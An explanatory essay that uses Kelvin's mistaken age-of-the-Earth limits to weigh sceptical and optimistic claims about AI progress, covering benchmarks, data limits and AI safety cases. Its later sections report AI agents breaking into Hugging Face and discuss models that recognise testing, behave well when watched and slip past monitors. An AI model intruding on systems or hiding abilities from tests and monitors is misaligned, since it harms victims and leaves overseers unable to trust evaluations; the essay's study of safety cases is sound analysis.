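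The formal problem also isn't specific to people, so the same reasoning would apply to recognising handwriting or translating French, which machines have learned to do well. In many intractable problems, the common cases are easy. For example, finding a protein's most stable shape is intractable in the usual simplified models, yet many real proteins fold in a fraction of a second.

Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove things about it, and account for the fact that each learning system finds some patterns easier to learn than others. Because of such a bias, a transformer that learns language badly in theory may learn real languages well. He thinks restricting the proof to part of the data would run into similar problems. Until someone overcomes these barriers, the theorem shows that no method can learn everything,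 but not whether a method can learn to behave like a person.

### Will the training text run out?

The argument about data is a forecast rather than a mathematical proof. Language models had improved mainly because developers trained larger networks on more text, and training a larger network most efficiently requires more text. But developers' use of human-written text had been growing much faster than the supply. Progress would slow when the text ran out unless something could replace it.

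In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text for training to run out before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that models would be training on roughly all public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. They also named possible ways round the shortage, including using text generated by models, learning from fields with more data, and learning more from the same text. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that training on ever more text would end because "we have but one internet".

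By then, developers had also begun improving their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The model produces its own training material, so the supply depends on how many problems have answers that a program can check. When DeepSeek trained a model this way in 2025, its score on a hard American school mathematics exam rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

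Models also do better when they use more computation to answer. When OpenAI tested o1 on the same exam in 2024, it solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. Its score rose to 83 per cent when it took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The last two gains required no more training.

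The argument was right that text is finite, and it may be right about when it will run out. Outsiders cannot check the date because the leading companies no longer publish what they train on. But the argument rested on the mistaken assumption that more human text was the only important source of improvement. At a debate reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind said he saw no sign of saturation and expected more data and computing power to keep raising performance.

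Reinforcement learning may have a limit too. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and it learns little for the computation it uses. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who co-wrote "Probing the Improbable", estimated from OpenAI's published curves that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at answer time would take about 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning. If he is right, the computation needed for further gains from reinforcement learning will grow very quickly.

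LeCun argues instead that text is the wrong kind of data. In 2024 he calculated that a child sees 50 times more data by the age of four than a model receives from its training text. In 2026 his figures were 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model, a difference of only about 20 per cent. The training sets had grown, but he had also reduced his estimate of what one fibre of the optic nerve carries from 10 bytes a second to 1. The comparison changes so much with one rough estimate that it is weak evidence, but his point that a child learns from seeing and acting does not depend on it.

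### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. These included the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, which asks how to ferry groups across a river in a small boat under certain rules. The researchers could check every move in the puzzles, and the models were less likely to have memorised the answers. They compared reasoning models with versions that did not reason at length, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

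The researchers found that on easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning models did clearly better. On hard puzzles the accuracy of both fell to zero. The models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, and giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that reasoning models delay the collapse but meet the same fundamental limits.

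*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days. Alex Lawsen, who works on AI safety grants, credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its main criticisms were that long solutions ran into the limit on how much a model may write, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Lawsen later said that he had begun the comment as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

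The criticism about River Crossing was right. With a boat for three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, and the Apple researchers had counted the models' failures on these cases. The criticism about length was only partly right. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes around ten tokens to write, so fifteen discs would need over 300,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models had. But the models were already failing at about ten discs, which need only about 10,000 tokens, so length alone does not explain the collapse.

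A Spanish group repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi they still failed at around eight discs, even when they could answer a few moves at a time. The Apple paper had therefore found a real weakness in carrying out long, exact procedures, but not a limit on the architecture, since the Cognizant system solved twenty discs that November and models can easily write a program that solves the puzzle.

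### The ARC tests

The ARC tests have tracked progress on unfamiliar problems for longer. François Chollet, a French software engineer, designed the first in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. In each task, the solver sees several pairs of coloured grids and must produce the grid that completes a new pair. People find most tasks easy, but language models scored close to zero for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model reached 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with far more computation.

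The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, then released harder ones. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, models without long reasoning scored zero and reasoning models scored in single digits, while the average person scored about 60 per cent. ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the system needs compared with people, not just on how many games it completes.

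| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best public reasoning models | Under 10 per cent | Launch |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54 per cent | About $16 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 per cent | About $1 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85 per cent | About $14 a task |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 per cent | Launch |
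| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30 per cent | Verified by the foundation |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63 per cent | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 per cent | Provider Adapter harness |

The last two rows come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Standard harness is the same for every company, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what stays in the model's input. The 63 per cent is therefore the figure to compare with the earlier scores, and it is still more than a hundred times the best result at launch six months before.

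Scores on both tests rose steeply from near zero within a year, so a score near zero is weak evidence of a limit. The higher scores do not show that the systems now reason as people do. Developers knew the format of each test and could train on similar tasks, and the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The scores also measure whole systems, including their harnesses and long chains of thought. Companies publish few details of how their newest models work, so outsiders cannot tell how much these differ from the transformers the sceptics had in mind.

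### Where the sceptics are still right

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better than his formula. At a forum in Seoul in October 2026, he accepted that language models excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but argued that most information in the world is much less predictable (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026). He said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen.

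LeCun's explanation is that a language model cannot reliably predict the consequences of an action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that these models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has made this claim for years, and he also has a financial interest in it, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build an alternative.

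The evidence for the gap LeCun describes is stronger than the evidence for his explanation of it. Robots also lack cheap, dexterous hands and large collections of recorded movement, and either shortage could hold them back whatever the network's design. LeCun does not claim that machines will never reach human intelligence. He said at Brown that researchers might, at best, be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards it, and he wrote in his slides that machines will eventually surpass people.

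## How far does the comparison between Kelvin and AI sceptics hold?

Kelvin's error looks like a warning to anyone who derives a limit on AI from a model of how present systems work. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A sceptic has a model of how current AI systems work and derives from it a limit on what they can do.
2. The limit holds only if the model includes every mechanism that could carry a system past it.
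3. Kelvin's limits on the ages of the Earth and the Sun depended on the same condition, and they were wrong because he left out convection in solid rock and nuclear fusion.
4. The sceptic's limit therefore deserves less confidence than its derivation suggests.

The table applies the first two steps to the main sceptical claims about AI.

| Claim | Does it derive a limit from a model? | Does the limit need a complete list of mechanisms? |
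|---|---|---|
| Errors multiply as a text gets longer | Yes | Yes, and the formula leaves out correction |
| A network of fixed depth can solve only certain problems | Yes, by a theorem | Only if someone applies it to systems that write out their steps |
| No feasible method can learn human-like behaviour | Yes, by a theorem | No, but it allows for the hardest possible data |
| Training text will run out | Yes, by a forecast | Only if someone concludes that progress must then stop |
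| Models fail at certain puzzles or household tasks | No, it reports a result | No |

The comparison fits LeCun's error formula best, because the mechanism it leaves out, correction, was as familiar an idea as convection.

People repeat Kelvin's mistake with the fixed-depth theorem only when they apply it to systems that use a chain of thought. The theorem of van Rooij and her colleagues covers every method of learning, so no new mechanism can overturn it, but it may not apply to human behaviour.

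A score of zero on a puzzle is an observation of one system on one day. It isn't derived from a model, as Kelvin's estimate was, so a missing mechanism cannot make it false. Anyone who reads it as a permanent limit also has to assume that later systems will resemble the one tested, and the ARC scores did not bear that out.

### What one failure can show

People still tell Kelvin's story because he was eminent and wrong by a large factor. Nobody has counted how often arguments like his fail, so his case is weak evidence about the failure rate.

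Suppose someone remembers 20 arguments that something is impossible, two of which failed, and puts the failure rate at 10 per cent. If she draws another case at random and it is a failure, her estimate should rise to 3 in 21, or 14 per cent. But if she went looking for a failure and found Kelvin, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent, because she would have found a failure whatever the true rate was.

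The conclusion about AI does not depend on how often scientists have been wrong about what is impossible, though. An omitted mechanism would invalidate a sceptic's limit on AI even if every physicist in history had been right. Kelvin's case also shows that a first-rate scientist can miss such a mechanism for decades, even after somebody has described it to him in print.

### A target that moves

Nobody could change the Earth's age to escape Kelvin's limit, but AI companies keep changing their systems to get past whatever stops them. The dispute over flying machines is a closer historical parallel.

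In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb, whose estimate of the Sun's age Kelvin had cited against Perry, wrote that a flying machine able to carry a person would require the discovery of some new metal or some new force. One of his reasons was that doubling a machine's dimensions multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. They had built a light petrol engine, good propellers and a way of steering, which were enough to carry one person. Their flight did not refute the rule about size, which aircraft designers still have to respect.

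The difference between the Earth and an AI system counts against the sceptics. Kelvin could be wrong only if convection was already happening inside the Earth, whereas engineers can add a mechanism that didn't exist when a sceptic wrote. But effort doesn't guarantee that there is a mechanism to find, as inventors worked on perpetual motion for centuries without success.

Because AI systems keep changing, it is also unclear which systems a sceptic's claim covers. LeCun said in 2024 that the flaw could not be fixed without a major redesign. Since then developers have added long chains of thought, reinforcement learning and outside tools, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the result is still the design he meant. Sceptics and critics can each defend their own verdict on his claim by choosing which changes count as a redesign.

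Kelvin's critics also had a kind of evidence that critics of the AI sceptics lack. Rock strata suggested that the Earth was older than he had calculated, before anyone knew why his calculation was wrong. The nearest equivalent for AI is the human brain, a physical object that does what the sceptics say machines cannot do. The brain is strong evidence against a limit on all possible machines, but weak evidence against a limit on transformers, which work very differently.

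### If the limit is wrong

Rejecting an argument that something cannot happen gives little reason to expect that it will. Perry thought physics allowed the Earth to be 4 billion years old, but he still thought, on physical grounds, that it was probably far younger. Suppose a reader thinks LeCun's formula is 90 per cent likely to fail to set a limit, and that if it does fail, language models have a 20 per cent chance of matching people at all office work by some date. She should then put the total chance at about 18 per cent. Even if the formula sets no limit, cost, scarce electricity or a lack of problems with checkable answers could stop the models from doing so.

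Many sceptics claim less than Kelvin did. Toby Ord estimates that further gains from reinforcement learning will need enormously more computation, which would make them expensive but not impossible. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually but considers language models a poor way to get there. A missing mechanism could upset either view, but neither assumes that every mechanism is known. Both require only that the known methods are expensive or clumsy and that nobody finds a much better one soon. Critics who answer these sceptics with Kelvin's story are answering a stronger claim than the sceptics made.

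A sceptic can be right about language models and still be wrong about when more capable AI will arrive, because researchers may invent another kind of system. History gives no clear guide to how long that takes. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, and seven years later language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But backpropagation, the method researchers use to train neural networks, dates from about 1970, and it took some 40 years to produce the image-recognition results that made the field grow rapidly.

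### Forecasts that extend a trend

People who predict rapid AI progress also rely on an incomplete list, because they assume that no unlisted obstacle will appear. John Joly made a similar mistake when he estimated the age of the oceans from their sodium without allowing for the sodium they lose.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and every 196 days since 2019. By the spring the best system had reached at least 16 hours. The table starts from 16 hours and shows how long it would take to reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). These are illustrative calculations, not METR's forecasts, and the slowdown in the last row is invented.

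| Assumed doubling time | Time until month-long tasks | Time until year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days throughout | 10 months | 20 months |
| 196 days throughout | 22 months | 45 months |
| 89 days at first, with each doubling taking half as long again as the last | 18 months | 93 months |

After two doublings, the steady fast trend and the slowing one differ by only about six weeks, which is hard to see in noisy measurements, but they reach year-long tasks six years apart. Kelvin's model and Perry's similarly agreed for the first 25 million years of cooling and then diverged. The two trends are even harder to tell apart at the top of METR's scale, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

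One advantage of a trend over a single derived limit is that the trend may already have continued despite obstacles. Language models kept improving after developers began to worry about the supply of text, partly because developers turned to reinforcement learning. That is some reason to expect developers to get round the next shortage too, though a weaker one if that shortage is of a different kind, such as electricity.

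Failed forecasts of success are also easy to find. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Single cases like Simon's and Kelvin's don't show how often forecasts of success or claims about limits turn out to be wrong.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ mainly in which mechanisms they allow for. In September, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and begin improving themselves, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Progress would accelerate in this way only if automated research kept producing gains faster than the remaining problems got harder, and if shortages of chips or power didn't hold it back. LeCun's forecast is at the slow end. He said at Brown that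 within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path. His forecast depends on no developer finding a way to give language models the understanding of the physical world that he thinks they lack.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts prepared for governments, treats three courses up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short; it could continue at its present rate; or it could speed up sharply if AI systems start to accelerate AI research. This range excludes about as little as William McGee's range for the age of the Earth did, but it is more useful because the report names the mechanisms that would decide the outcome, so readers can watch for them.

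### Assurances that a system is safe

A developer who says that an AI system cannot do serious harm is also making an impossibility argument. In other industries, engineers put such claims into safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one type, the "inability" argument, in which the developer tries to show that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm.

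The usual evidence that an AI system lacks a dangerous skill is that testers tried to elicit it and failed. But a system can have a skill that a test does not bring out, as the experiments with the word "Wait" showed for self-correction. The harness also affects scores, so testers who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 would have underestimated the system.

Overlooking a mechanism has worse consequences when a developer argues that a system cannot do something dangerous than when a sceptic argues that AI cannot do something useful. If LeCun has overlooked one, a system does useful work that he said it could not do, whereas a developer's oversight may let a system help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Attackers can also alter the system after the developer has finished testing, by connecting it to new tools or training it on data the testers never had.

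Developers have a motive to find their systems safe, too. Barrett and colleagues describe building a safety case as motivated reasoning, and warn that a developer looking for confirmation may test a model on tasks less likely to reveal the dangerous skill. AI companies usually want their systems to do well on a benchmark, so a low score there is better evidence of inability than a low score on a test the developer hoped the system would fail.

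#### How safety cases handle unknown flaws

Barrett and colleagues work through a template for arguing that deploying a system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this claim into two parts. The first is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, which testers can examine. The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on noticing new attacks after release and switching the system off within seven days.

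That plan depends on several claims, including that monitoring will detect every novel attack within a day and that the company will take the system offline within a day of finding the case unsound. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assign probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent to three of these claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 43 per cent. This one fragment has seven components, and each would need to be about 99.3 per cent certain to give 95 per cent confidence in the fragment as a whole. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future.

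They also see a difficulty with the monitoring. A developer adds monitoring because some dangers are unknown, but cannot be sure it will detect a danger whose nature nobody knows. Someone then has to judge the remaining risk without a description of the danger. They suggest, as one possible way forward, relying more on resilience, where the developer would argue that the world could absorb the harm and recover.

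Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small language model, playing roles such as economist and policy analyst, how likely each doubt about the template was to prove justified. The estimates were 69 per cent for the worry that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and 67 per cent for the worry that companies have an incentive not to shut a system down. These estimates were made before anyone had tried to resolve the doubts. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this is weak support because the copies share the same training, much as Helmholtz, Newcomb and Kelvin shared the assumption that the Sun's heat came from contraction.

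Their more practical advice is to appoint challengers to look for flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They report that outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. They also recommend a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its safety case has failed and identifies the most likely cause. Their checklist has an entry for "unknown unknowns", but it covers only whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable.

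Challengers can find the kind of flaw that Perry found, where the first team dismissed or forgot a known process, though Perry had no power to make Kelvin answer him. No reviewer in 1862 could have told Kelvin about fusion, which was still unknown. A developer can only allow for that kind of gap by leaving a safety margin or limiting what the system could damage.

#### OpenAI's guidelines

Such arguments became urgent in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour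 emerges at each level of capability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished system.

To address unknown flaws, the guidelines have staff write pre-mortems as a form of dissent and developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They also include an item called "residual risk completeness". In his summary of the post, thezvi praises the list as a large improvement but worries about "the enumeration pattern", apparently meaning the habit of naming risks one by one and treating the list as the whole danger. He does not think that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Including an item on completeness doesn't make the list complete, and Kelvin's age limits had the same weakness.

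OpenAI recognised this problem in 2023, when it planned a dedicated workstream to look for "unknown unknowns" beyond the risks it already tracked. The plan appeared in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. But failing to find something, as physicists in Kelvin's time failed to find another source of the Sun's heat, is strong evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it.

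By November 2026 the company had made safety cases part of its process, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason not to rely on a single safeguard. Several layers of protection are better than one if, unlike Kelvin's arguments from cooling and rotation, they fail for different reasons. If a model can tell when someone is watching, it might behave well in the tests and also avoid alerting the monitors, so a single unexpected skill would weaken two layers.

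### Perry's questions

Perry did not know the age of the Earth. He looked for the assumption that mattered most to Kelvin's answer, changed it and worked out what followed. His method suggests four questions for anyone who claims that something will or will not happen:

1. Which assumption, if relaxed, moves the answer most?
2. What evidence bears on that assumption?
3. What does evidence from another field suggest?
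4. What result would change the author's mind?

We can test the comparison with Kelvin on LeCun's sceptical claim that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they cannot reliably predict the consequences of actions. We can also test it on the optimistic claim that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete will keep doubling every 89 days, so that they will manage year-long projects in under two years.

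LeCun's answer depends most on the assumption that developers cannot add the missing ability to a language model, for instance by training it on video, robot movements or simulated practice. If they can, the limit no longer applies. His comparison of the data a child sees with the data in a training set matters much less, because a different estimate of the data the optic nerve carries would not change the limit. The optimistic claim depends most on the doubling time staying constant. In the table above, a modest slowdown changes the result from 20 months to 93.

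The poor performance of household robots doesn't test LeCun's assumption, because it has other possible causes. A fairer test would give the same robot and data to two systems, one built on a language model and the other on the kind of world model he recommends. If the language-model system kept failing where the other succeeded, that would support him. The optimist needs measurements on tasks longer than 16 hours, and on tasks whose results no program can check, where reinforcement learning has less feedback to learn from. If the doubling time is much longer on such tasks, the forecast for ordinary work is too fast.

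Psychologists and neuroscientists can tell LeCun how much of a child's skill comes from experience and how much from inherited brain structure. Children show that learning from few examples is possible, but this doesn't rule out a language model learning the same things from many. The optimist should ask electrical engineers and chip manufacturers how quickly they can expand the supply of power and chips. Employers can say whether systems that pass long tests also finish long projects, just as geologists could say whether the strata would fit into Kelvin's 20 million years.

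Neither claim comes with a clear answer to the fourth question. LeCun has kept his conclusion while his arguments for it have changed. He could name a household task, a level of reliability and a date, and say in advance which changes to a language model would count as the redesign he called for. The optimist could say that a full year without a doubling, about four times the expected interval, would refute the trend. Kelvin did better than either in 1862, when he listed the experiments on molten rock that could alter his result, but he did not say what would persuade him that solid rock could flow.
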